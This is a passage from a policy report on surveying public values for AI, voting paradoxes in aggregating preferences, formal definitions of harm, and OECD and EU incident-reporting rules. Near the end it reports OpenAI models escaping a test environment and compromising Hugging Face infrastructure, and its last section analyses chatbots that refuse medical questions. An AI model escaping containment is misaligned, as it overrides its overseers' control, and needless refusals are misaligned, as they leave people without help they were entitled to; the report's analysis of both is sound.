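Free-text answers let people name values that aren't on the researchers' list. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 such answers from PRISM, an earlier survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. PRISM asked them to write two to five sentences instructing an AI model how to behave. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and no other value was a positive request in more than 23%.

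Only 2% asked for privacy, the principle that came first in Carroll's experiment. Both results can be right, because people may not think of privacy when they describe how a chatbot should behave but still prefer it when they see it on a list. A committee that relied on only one of these methods could therefore badly misjudge how much people value privacy.

The people who asked for truth wanted different things. Some wanted claims that experts agree on, while others wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves. A few wanted facts that others find offensive. On a disputed question about diet, for example, these requests could lead to three different answers.

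People disagreed about other wishes. About 15% mentioned whether AI should seem human; of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Another 11% mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what a model will say. Of these, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them, often because they saw them as censorship. Many people also attached conditions, such as wanting a model to avoid abusive language unless the user asks for it. The percentages are approximate, because two researchers who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately.

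Interviews can explore meanings further, though with far fewer people. *Lost in Translation* asked 14 experts in 10 countries to define five common values, including privacy, transparency and fairness, in their own cultural context. Several described privacy as something a family or community decides together. On transparency, one expert described farmers who became uncomfortable about sharing data because nobody could explain how an AI system predicted rain. Publishing the source code would not have helped them. Some experts thought a system could not be fair if people had no means of using it. By that standard, a model that made equally few mistakes for every ethnic group would still be unfair in a village without electricity, because people there could not use it.

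The team identified 62 suitable people, of whom 14 completed interviews, and all 14 work on or study AI. The interviews therefore show that these meanings exist, but not how common they are.

### Judging a model's responses

To learn how people want AI to behave, some researchers show them responses a model might give. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same responses by the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

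The 80% figure depends on one AI model's interpretation of the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced it. All participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI then decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt, postpone or reject, considering risks that participants could not see in a single conversation, such as mass political persuasion. Those risks are a reasonable ground for overruling a survey, but the process gave the public only an advisory role.

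People can also choose only among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team selected responses to reflect different values. For example, a chatbot can comfort a grieving user by appealing to faith or by giving secular advice. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their responses were almost all secular and focused on individual autonomy, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

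If a developer asks people to choose among four responses from such a model, the public will seem more secular than it is, because on average only 15% of sets included a response that reflected traditional values. When Zhang's team told the models to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. OpenAI had taken a similar precaution by generating three of its four responses to represent different opinions.

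### What the largest surveys found

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between imaginary regulations for AI at work, in policing and in war. They chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation. Participants in all seven countries chose the safety proposals more often, though in China the difference could have been due to chance.

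Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, although their government has proposed global arrangements. The survey is less helpful for judging an AI system's behaviour, because people mean different things by "safety". Someone who wants chatbots to refuse offensive requests and someone who worries about cyberattacks would both choose "safety".

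Knowing a society's general values is a poor substitute for asking its people about AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional World Values Survey data, in which 40,960 people in 24 countries judged whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted people into 11 groups by their wider values and social position, leaving out their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49% to 62% between groups, and most of the disagreement was within them. Optimism about science predicted people's views best. Secular thinking was associated with favourable views in one group and, less certainly, with unfavourable views in another.

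More specific questions are more useful to a committee. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, surveys about 1,000 people at a time on an online platform called Remesh. According to its *Global Dialogues*, participants answer and discuss questions in sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73% wanted to actively discourage such attachment. A committee could turn these answers into separate criteria for adults and children.

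### Who is missing

The project calls its sample representative. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested this, and Hadfield is at the same organisation. Their index divides people into categories and compares each category's share of the sample, p, with its share of the world's population, q:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum of |p − q| over all categories)

Suppose half the world lived in the countryside but only 10% of a sample did. The difference would be 0.4 for both rural and urban people, so the index would be 0.6. To match the population, the researchers would have to replace 40% of the sample.

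The Global Dialogues score 0.99 for gender alone but only about 0.34 when the categories combine country, gender and age. Even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 people could score at most 0.79, because there are nearly 2,700 such categories.

Researchers can correct for underrepresented groups by giving more weight to the members they reached, but this makes the results less precise. In the rural example, each rural answer would have to count nine times as much as an urban one, and 1,000 answers would be only as informative as 360 from a balanced sample. A typical round of the Global Dialogues is equivalent to about 189 answers from a balanced sample when weighted by country, gender and age, and about 96 when weighted by country and urban or rural residence. The World Values Survey covers fewer countries and so matches the world's population less well, but its samples are so large that a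 typical round is equivalent to about 5,700 such answers.

Weighting cannot make up for leaving people out of a survey, and it cannot help if the rural people who join online panels differ from their neighbours who don't. *AI and Human Development* describes a survey by UNDP, the UN's development agency, of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries and 36 languages. Most interviews were by telephone, according to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*. Telephone interviews reach people without internet access, but it would be impractical to read out four long chatbot responses for them to rank.

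Projects that go beyond surveys and involve the public in developing AI are also concentrated in a few places. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps 131 of them, 71 of which are in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya, although it includes only documented projects and will miss many others.

Some people whom researchers do reach have little experience with AI. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of respondents in a global study felt they did not understand AI, or when and how people use it. Gallup, the polling company, expects to find many people who have heard of AI but never used it, and wants to represent them meaningfully. It tested its questions beforehand in interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Non-users matter to a standard because AI can affect them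 too, for example when a bank uses it to assess their loans.

### What opinions can and cannot show

A survey can test what officials say about their societies' values. It can also show whether people understand a proposed criterion and could accept a compromise.

A majority can be wrong. Most Moral Machine players would spare a child over an old person, but Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any such distinction by age in 2017. Surveying more people would not settle whether the commission was right.

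Stated preferences also differ from behaviour. Carroll's team notes that people who say they value privacy still use services that put it at risk. They may care less than they say, or they may have no good alternative. Preferences adapt to circumstances, so a patient who has never seen a doctor might be satisfied with a chatbot that a patient in Oslo would complain about. It would be unfair to conclude that the first patient deserves less. A committee should therefore treat surveys as evidence about people's interests and what they mean by their words, but still give reasons for its standard.

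### Three blocs and no winner

Suppose a committee has excellent surveys on what an AI system should do when a user asks for satire about a religion. The system could refuse, answer with a warning that the text may offend, or answer without a warning. In this example, the world's population divides into three equal blocs.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Refuse | Warn | Answer |
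| Bloc B | Warn | Answer | Refuse |
| Bloc C | Answer | Refuse | Warn |

All three rankings are reasonable. Bloc A wants to protect believers from insult. Bloc B likes caution but dislikes censorship even more. Bloc C wants free expression and would rather have a plain refusal than a lecture.

The committee compares the options in pairs. Blocs A and C prefer refusing to warning, blocs A and B prefer warning to answering, and blocs B and C prefer answering to refusing. Every option therefore loses to another by two to one, and two-thirds of the world will want to replace whichever one the committee picks. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

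A chair who knows the rankings can exploit the cycle to get any result by saving the preferred option for the last vote. If the committee first votes between refusing and warning, refusing wins but then loses to answering. If it first votes between answering and refusing, answering wins but then loses to warning.

If every possible ranking were equally likely, a large population would produce a cycle over three options about 9% of the time. Real opinions are not random and probably cycle less often. OpenAI has published its participants' rankings, so researchers could check them for cycles.

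### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not limited to majority voting. He considered every rule that takes people's rankings of three or more options and produces a collective ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- **Collective ordering.** The result ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never goes round in a circle.
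- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator.** There is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting on pairs fails only the second condition, as the satire example shows. A committee that wants a collective ranking has to give up one of the other conditions or use more information than rankings contain.

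Scoring methods violate independence. In the best-known one, the Borda count, a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a last choice none, so all three options in the example tie with three points each. If bloc B then decides that refusing is better than answering, but still prefers warning to both, refusing rises to four points and overtakes warning, even though nobody has changed how they rank those two.

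Developers already use something similar, often without presenting it as a choice of voting rule. In one common method of training language models, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score responses to predict which one people will prefer. Scores always put responses in order, so the reward model produces a ranking even if the public's preferences form a cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2024 that this training implicitly combines conflicting preferences by Borda count. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that a single reward model lets the majority's preferences absorb those of minorities.

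In approval voting, people mark every option they could accept, which rankings do not show. If bloc A accepts refusing and warning, while the others accept only their first choice, warning wins. If instead only bloc C accepts two options, refusing wins, even though the rankings are the same. Approval voting therefore gives up Arrow's assumption that rankings alone decide the result. It suits international negotiation, where governments often look for a text they can tolerate, but a bloc can gain by pretending it could never accept a compromise.

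Restricting the domain of allowed rankings gives up the first condition. The three options lie on a line from strict to permissive, with warning in the middle. If everyone preferred options closer to their own favourite on that line, nobody would put warning last. Bloc C would then rank it second, and warning would beat both alternatives by two to one. A committee cannot make people rank the options this way, but discussion may make such rankings more common. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) found that people's rankings fitted a shared line better after organised deliberation, especially on issues they had thought little about before.

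If the chair's ranking always becomes the collective one, the system violates the last condition, which rules out a dictator. A developer that consults the public but keeps the final decision has similar power. A chair who steps in only to break cycles is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, but the system then violates independence. In the satire example, whether the chair decides between refusing and warning depends on how people rank answering.

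The committee could also keep the existing rule unless more than two-thirds of its members want a particular replacement. This would prevent an endless cycle of replacements, but none of the two-to-one majorities would be large enough to change the existing rule, so whoever wrote it would get their way.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should make these decisions deliberately, drawing on the long study of voting. One danger they discuss is near-duplicate responses. Suppose the satire survey includes a second, slightly worse warning, which every bloc ranks just below the original. With four options, a first choice earns three points. The original warning now wins with six points, against five for refusing and four for answering, although nobody's opinion has changed. Language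 models can produce near-duplicates with very little effort, so the wording of the options in a careless survey could easily determine the result.

### How much each vote counts

Real blocs are not equal, so a worldwide rule also needs weights. If each person counts equally, India and China have more than a third of the votes. If each state counts equally, as in the UN General Assembly, Norway has as much influence as India, which has about 260 times as many people. As a compromise for designing surveys, Hadfield and Konya suggest weighting each group by the square root of its population. India would then count for about 16 times as much as Norway.

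Each of these choices is defensible. Counting people treats individuals as equals, while counting states protects small countries and suits a text that governments have to carry out. None of them solves the satire problem, because the cycle persists unless one bloc has at least half the total weight, and a bloc with more than half would win every vote.

A minority has most reason to fear being outvoted when users want to mock its religion. The committee could protect it by excluding some responses before anyone votes, such as satire that incites violence against believers. It could also require support from every bloc. Suppose 90%, 45% and 35% of the three blocs could accept refusing, while 60%, 58% and 50% could accept warning. Refusing has slightly more support on average, but the committee would choose warning if it compared the two options by their support in the least satisfied bloc.

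Remesh does something like this when it selects statements that people in different groups support. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the platform has to estimate how people would have voted on statements they never saw, and its estimates are reportedly right 75 to 80% of the time. The organisers also define the groups in advance, so a small sect that they count as part of a larger religion gets no protection of its own.

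Connor, a researcher at Leiden University, argues more broadly that Polis, a similar platform, produces "illusions of consensus" because its developers treat consensus as a pattern for software to find instead of something people achieve by talking to one another. These patterns can still help a committee find compromises, but it should ask the participants whether they accept the winning statement before calling it agreed. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not do this with its proposed changes.

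### One rule or many

The three blocs may not need a single rule. Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to make AI serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. An "Overton" system presents the range of reasonable answers to a question. A "steerable" system adopts a particular perspective when asked. A "distributional" system gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

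An Overton system works well for questions such as whether religious satire is wrong, because it can explain several views at once. It helps less when a user asks for the satire itself, because the system must either write it or not. A distributional system would refuse, warn and answer a third of the time each. That might be useful for simulating a survey, but it would treat users who made the same request differently by chance.

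A steerable system could refuse in bloc A's countries, warn in bloc B's and answer in bloc C's. Each government would get its first choice, so the cycle would no longer matter. But Zhang's team found wide differences within all five countries it studied, so a national setting would suit many residents badly.

Letting each user choose avoids that problem and is the obvious solution for matters such as how human a chatbot should sound. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal by Kirk and colleagues for "personalisation within bounds", which would let people adjust a model to their liking as long as they respect certain community rules. The bounds are necessary because the user is often not the only person affected. Someone who asks for a thousand insulting posts about a small local congregation will be happy with a permissive setting, but the congregation's members had no say in it.

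A shared standard could therefore leave private jokes to the user's settings and apply one worldwide limit to campaigns against people who never agreed to take part. Governments would still disagree about where to set that limit, but they would have fewer questions to vote on. Someone would also have to choose the default setting for new users, many of whom will never change it. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several defaults that reflect different values. Users could pick one at the start.

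## Defining harm and benefit so that assessors count the same things

Suppose governments agree on a worldwide limit on using AI to harm people who never consented to take part. Someone then sends a thousand insulting AI-written posts to a small congregation. Nobody loses money or leaves the congregation, but several members sleep badly for a month. One assessor may record this as a harm and another as a mere annoyance, although both have read the same posts and the same agreement.

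### The choices hidden in the word

An assessor can call an outcome a harm only by comparing it with some other state of affairs, called the baseline. Suppose the chatbot told the woman with the sudden headache to lie down, and she suffered lasting brain damage. The chatbot harmed her if the baseline is a competent doctor's advice, but not if it is the advice of a neighbour who would have told her the same thing. If she had been about to leave for the clinic when she picked up her phone, it harmed her badly. The two officials disagreed about this chatbot because they used different baselines.

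Assessors also have to decide whose interests count and over what period. A test that measured only effects on users would miss any harm to other people, such as members of a user's congregation, and a week-long trial of a companion chatbot would miss any isolation that developed over two years.

Two other choices cause more argument. One is whether failing to help someone counts as harming them, as when a chatbot refuses to discuss the headache. The other is whether benefits to some people can offset harms to others. Most people accept a surgeon's cut if the same patient recovers, but they are less comfortable telling translators who have lost half their income that readers gained more than the translators lost.

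### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. This definition fits ordinary cases well and keeps an assessor from blaming a chatbot for a headache the user already had.

The account has trouble when something else would have caused the same outcome. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on this account the heart attack did him no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military version. A drone bombs a refugee camp, mistaking it for the camp of a rebel group that is about to kill all the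 refugees. The refugees would have died either way, but few people would say the drone did not harm them.

Chatbots could easily produce such cases, because different models often give similar answers. Suppose the woman asks two chatbots, both tell her to lie down, and either answer alone would have persuaded her. Removing one answer would not have changed what she did, so each developer could blame the other.

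Omissions are a second difficulty. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, the counterfactual account seems to imply that he harmed Robin, who would have been better off with the clubs. By that reasoning, a company harms everyone it does not give a free subscription. But ignoring all omissions would also be wrong, since someone who forgets a promise to water a neighbour's plants has plausibly harmed the neighbour.

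The account is also hard to apply to people who do not exist yet, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a fertility clinic uses AI to select embryos, and a fault makes it choose one with a painful inherited disease over a healthy one. The resulting child has a hard life that is still worth living. Without the fault, her parents would have had a different child and she would never have existed, so the fault has not made her worse off. The same reasoning applies to AI that influences a country's energy policy, because large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is alive a century later.

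An assessor could compare the two possible children's lives and call the fault bad because it led to the worse one. That seems right, but it gives up the idea that every harm is done to a particular person. Alternatively, the assessor could count a person as harmed if a decision leaves her below a decent standard of life, but governments would then have to agree on that standard.

Bradley concluded from difficulties like these that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with clearer ideas. Regulators cannot easily replace it. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposal for its AI Act.

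### Two treatments that leave 80 patients alive

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the counterfactual account into a formula and uses two medical treatments to show why it matters. Suppose 100 patients have a disease that would kill 50 of them without treatment.

| | No treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive, of the 50 who would survive untreated | 50 | 50 | 40 |
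| Alive, of the 50 who would die untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Total alive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Patients the treatment saves | – | 30 | 40 |
| Patients the treatment kills | – | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments leave 80 patients alive, but only Treatment B harms anyone compared with no treatment. The formula compares each patient's actual well-being, U, with what it would have been under a default action, which here is giving no treatment:

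harm = average of max(0, U under the default − actual U)

benefit = average of max(0, actual U − U under the default)

If U is 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies, Treatment A has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while Treatment B has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that benefit minus harm always equals the change in average well-being. That change is 0.3 for both treatments, so a test based only on totals cannot distinguish them.

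Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer the treatment that kills nobody. A patient might reasonably not care, since she has an 80% chance of living either way and doesn't know which group she is in. But the harm figure is useful even to her. If doctors learned to recognise the patients who would survive untreated, they could give Treatment B only to the others, and 90 of the 100 would live, compared with at most 80 under Treatment A. An assessor who saw only the totals would have no reason to look for this improvement.

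Researchers can't get the harm figure from an ordinary clinical trial. The trial would find 50 survivors in every 100 untreated patients and 80 in every 100 on either treatment. Those totals don't show how many of the 20 who died on Treatment B would have lived untreated, which could be anywhere from 0 to 20. To narrow the range, researchers need to know how the patients died, for example whether from the disease or from liver damage caused by the drug.

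The same caution applies to trials of AI. In the Kenyan trial, failure rates were similar with and without AI advice. This could mean that the advice made little difference, or that it helped some patients and harmed about as many others. Reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the system, which is better evidence against the second possibility than the averages are.

### How much weight to give harm

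A developer or regulator who cares more about causing harm than about missing a benefit can build this preference into a score:

score = average well-being − λ × harm

The number λ (lambda) measures aversion to harm. If λ is zero, the two treatments tie, and if it is positive, Treatment A wins. Suppose an improved Treatment B saves 45 of the patients who would otherwise die but still kills 10 who would have lived, leaving 85 alive. It beats Treatment A only if λ is below 0.5, meaning that a death the treatment causes counts as less than 1.5 times as bad as one it fails to prevent. Choosing λ is a moral decision, and assessors who use the formula at least have to state their choice.

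Harm can sometimes be reduced with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using results from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. According to the model, a somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

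The method also separates harm from risk. For example, Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. An assistant that only maximises her expected return multiplies her stake by 20, so if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An assistant that penalises all uncertainty may cancel the investment, even though it could have made a trade certain to earn her $10 more, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises only the losses it causes never lowers her expected return.

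Richens and colleagues proved that scoring a system only on its actions and their outcomes cannot reliably prevent harm. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some change in circumstances after which the best-scoring behaviour is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would do at least as well on average while harming people less. Retraining the system in the new circumstances does not help if the scoring stays the same. The theorem doesn't show that such changes are common, and it assumes the counterfactual definition and a chosen default. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a medical system with good average results in London will be equally harmless in Nairobi.

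### What people are entitled to expect

Beckers and colleagues instead define harm relative to a default level of well-being for the person. An action harms her if she ends up below that default and if taking that action rather than an alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test of causation solves the Batman problem by holding some actual facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If an assessor holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. When two chatbots give the same fatal advice, the two answers together count as the cause and each answer counts as part of it, so the developers can no longer use each other's chatbots as an excuse.

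The default level helps assessors decide whether an omission is harmful. If Batman does not give Robin golf clubs, Robin is not below his default, because he had no reason to expect them. He would be below it if he had been Batman's caddie for years and received new clubs every season. Similarly, an American waiter who depends on tips is arguably worse off than he was entitled to expect if a customer leaves none, but a waiter in a European country where tips are unusual is not. Two assessors can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about harm because people in their countries expect different things.

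Beckers and colleagues also consider a self-driving car with a stationary car in its path. It will crash in eight seconds, but its designers have assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so it steers into a safety fence. This injures the driver, Bob, less badly than a collision would have. Under their definition, the car harmed Bob if his default is to be uninjured, but it did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, since he could have swerved and avoided both the collision and the fence. If he could have done so, the car strictly harmed him. The definition does not settle whether Bob or the designers are right, but it makes clear that they disagree about which options the car had.

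The two research groups have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent who takes the default action can never cause harm. If the default is to follow the guidelines, a doctor who follows them does zero harm even when the patient has a rare allergic reaction and ends up much worse off. Richens and colleagues answer that their critics' use of a default level of well-being can make harmless actions look harmful, and that their critics' definition is too hard to compute for realistic models, including the drug model Richens and colleagues use. Beckers and colleagues expect real disputes to involve so few variables that the difficulty of computing harm won't matter. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), extends the definition to uncertain outcomes.

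Whether Treatment A harms anyone depends on the default. It fails to save 20 patients, while Treatment B would fail to save only 10 from the same group, so at least 10 of the patients who die on Treatment A would have lived on Treatment B. If both treatments were available, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that choosing Treatment A harmed those patients if the default is survival, but harmed nobody if the default is what would have happened without treatment. A hospital and a bereaved family could easily disagree about which default to use, so a standard should state its default before anyone applies it.

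### The OECD's incidents and hazards

Officials have taken a more practical approach by listing kinds of harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions. Experts and officials discussed them for more than 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of a listed kind. An AI hazard is one that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. If the woman dies because of the headache advice, that is an incident. If her sister ignores the chatbot and drives her to hospital in time, that is a hazard, because the OECD's definition includes near misses.

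In the OECD's list, harm to health includes psychological harm, so the congregation's month of bad sleep might qualify. Harm to property includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. Harm from misuse counts, and harm that occurs before release can count too, such as copyright infringement during training. Small incidents can add up to a serious one. The OECD also defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

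The OECD leaves the threshold for harm open. An incident needs only some harm of a listed kind, and a serious incident needs serious harm, which each country may define for itself. The wording therefore has the same weakness as "undue harm" in the OECD's principles. It also includes no test of causation, so assessors cannot use it to decide how to treat the two chatbots.

In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The form has 29 entries, chosen from 88 in four existing schemes, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, supporting material, information about the submitter, how the AI system was involved, how severe the event was and what type of harm it caused. The country, the date and the name of the system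 are optional.

Anyone may submit a report, which helps bring in cases that companies would rather not disclose. But the submitter chooses the severity from a menu running from "hazard" to "disaster", so a user in Lima and a regulator in Oslo could label the same event differently. Perset and colleagues see some value in this, because studying the differences could show how people in different places perceive incidents. Until someone studies them, comparing the number of serious incidents in two countries would be unwise.

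### What the European Union would make companies report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, defined by a similar list of harms, to national authorities. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that one harm of any listed kind is enough to require a report and that the list is not ranked by importance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what counts as serious.

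| Harm | OECD incident | OECD serious incident | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm | Death or serious harm | Death or serious harm; the draft includes any condition that needs a hospital stay |
| Critical infrastructure | Any disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Serious violations | Breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights; the draft counts only significant, large-scale ones |
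| Property and environment | Any harm | Serious harm | Serious harm; for property, the draft requires damage above 5% of the purchase price |
| Communities | Any harm | Serious harm | Not listed |
| Near misses | Counted as hazards | Counted as serious hazards | Not covered |

The two lists resemble each other partly because the OECD based its definitions on the draft Act, and the European Commission wants its reporting to align with the OECD's. The reporting thresholds differ considerably between kinds of harm. Under the draft guidance, one patient's night in hospital could trigger a report, but a system's rejection of one job applicant because of her ethnicity might not, unless the system treats others the same way. The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. Assessors would therefore hear about single injuries but learn of discrimination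 mainly once it had become widespread.

The draft adopts a version of the counterfactual account of causation. An incident or malfunction caused a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The quoted phrase would resolve the Batman case, since a death by cannonball is a different death from one by heart attack. It would not help much with the two chatbots, because the woman would have stayed at home in the same way if either had been silent.

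The draft uses more than one baseline. It describes a malfunction partly as a failure to reach the performance that the provider promised in its technical documents, so the baseline is the promised performance. But in one of its examples, a system wrongly labels a patient as low risk, which causes a doctor to miss a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. Here the baseline is the doctor working without the system. Suppose a provider promises that its system finds 90% of tumours, and it does. A patient whose tumour the system missed could have a case under the second baseline but perhaps not under the first.

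The draft also excludes harm caused by users' wrong and unexpected behaviour, whereas the OECD counts harm from any misuse. A provider might argue that leaving out a symptom is the user's error, but the British study of chatbot users suggests that this error is foreseeable.

Several of the report's medical cases may fall outside Article 73. If an AI system is itself a medical device, its provider needs to report only breaches of fundamental rights under this article, because medical device law has its own reporting rules. A general chatbot may not count as a high-risk system. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template for these reports adds serious cybersecurity breaches, with a deadline of five days. Deaths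 must be reported to the authorities within ten days and serious harm to health within fifteen.

OpenAI made such a disclosure in 2026, after its models escaped a test environment in July and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Under the OECD's definitions, the event would be an incident if it damaged Hugging Face's property, and it would still have been a hazard if OpenAI had stopped the escape in time.

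The rules for high-risk systems have also been delayed. They were due to apply from August 2026, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it is less clear when companies will have to follow it in practice.

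### Why benefit has no matching definition

The OECD's form has 29 entries, and none covers whether the AI system helped anyone. A submitter can record deaths, injuries and financial losses, but not lives saved. This is partly because the form derives from product recalls and incident databases, which exist to find faults. Benefits also tend not to involve an event that anyone would report. A patient whom a chatbot correctly sends to hospital has no reason to write to a regulator, and companies already publicise their successes.

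A deeper reason is that governments can agree that a death is bad without agreeing on what makes a life go well, and the law more often forbids people to injure strangers than requires them to help. Benefit can be defined, and Richens and colleagues define it as the mirror image of harm, but Beckers and colleagues doubt that the two are always symmetrical. Any definition of benefit also needs a baseline, and the two officials still disagree about which one to use.

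The omission can mislead a regulator who relies on incident counts. If AI systems recommended the two treatments, Treatment B would lead to 10 reported deaths and Treatment A to none. A system that recommended no treatment would also lead to no reports, although 50 patients would die. An assessor needs both columns, measured from the same baseline, because incident counts leave out everyone whom either treatment saves, and totals don't show the 10 people whom Treatment B kills.

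### When a chatbot refuses

This gap matters most when an AI system withholds useful help. Suppose the woman with the headache asks whether she needs a doctor urgently, and the chatbot replies that it cannot give medical advice. She goes to bed and dies of a bleed that a hospital could have treated.

The official who compares the chatbot with a competent doctor would say that the refusal harmed her. The official who compares it with the help she could otherwise get would have to say that it did not, because she was no worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. By this lower standard, a chatbot that refuses every medical question harms nobody, even though the second official chose the standard to keep chatbots available to people without doctors. To object to such a chatbot, that official would have to count lost benefits as well as harms.

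The formal definitions give similar results. If the default action is silence, Richens and colleagues' formula gives every refusal a harm of zero. Under Beckers and colleagues' approach, a refusal can be a harm if the user was entitled to expect an answer, much as the caddie expected golf clubs. That expectation can grow over time. If a health ministry closes its telephone advice line because most callers now use a chatbot, a later refusal by the chatbot leaves people with less help than they had before it was introduced.

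The nearest category in the OECD's reporting form is "failure to act", which covers a system that did not respond to a problem "it was expected to handle". The OECD's example is a fraud detector that misses suspicious transactions. A chatbot sold as a health assistant would fit if it ignored a medical emergency, but for a general chatbot the form doesn't specify whose expectations count. The EU's draft has a similar gap, because a system designed to refuse is performing as intended when it refuses. A developer could therefore avoid a finding of malfunction by promising that the system will do less.

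A regulator that counts harmful answers but not harmful refusals gives developers a reason to make their systems refuse more often. Each refusal avoids an answer that might be counted as harmful, and people harmed by refusals seldom complain because they do not know what they would have learned from a good answer. People with no doctor nearby would probably be harmed most.

Not every refusal should count as a harm. Developers do not owe everyone an answer to everything, and some refusals protect other people. Refusing to say how much of a medicine would kill an adult without leaving traces may inconvenience an honest novelist but save a life. A refusal can also be partial. A chatbot that declines to diagnose a woman's headache but tells her to seek emergency care has given her the most important part of a good answer.

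A workable definition could count a refusal as a harm when the user had good reason to expect help, the system could have helped without endangering anyone else, and the refusal left her worse off than that help would have. Assessors would still have to estimate what she would have done with a good answer, but they already make a similar estimate when they decide whether a bad answer harmed her. Countries could try this without renegotiating the OECD's form, which allows those who run their own reporting systems to make adjustments. A health ministry, for example, could add one question about refusals and another about patients the system helped.

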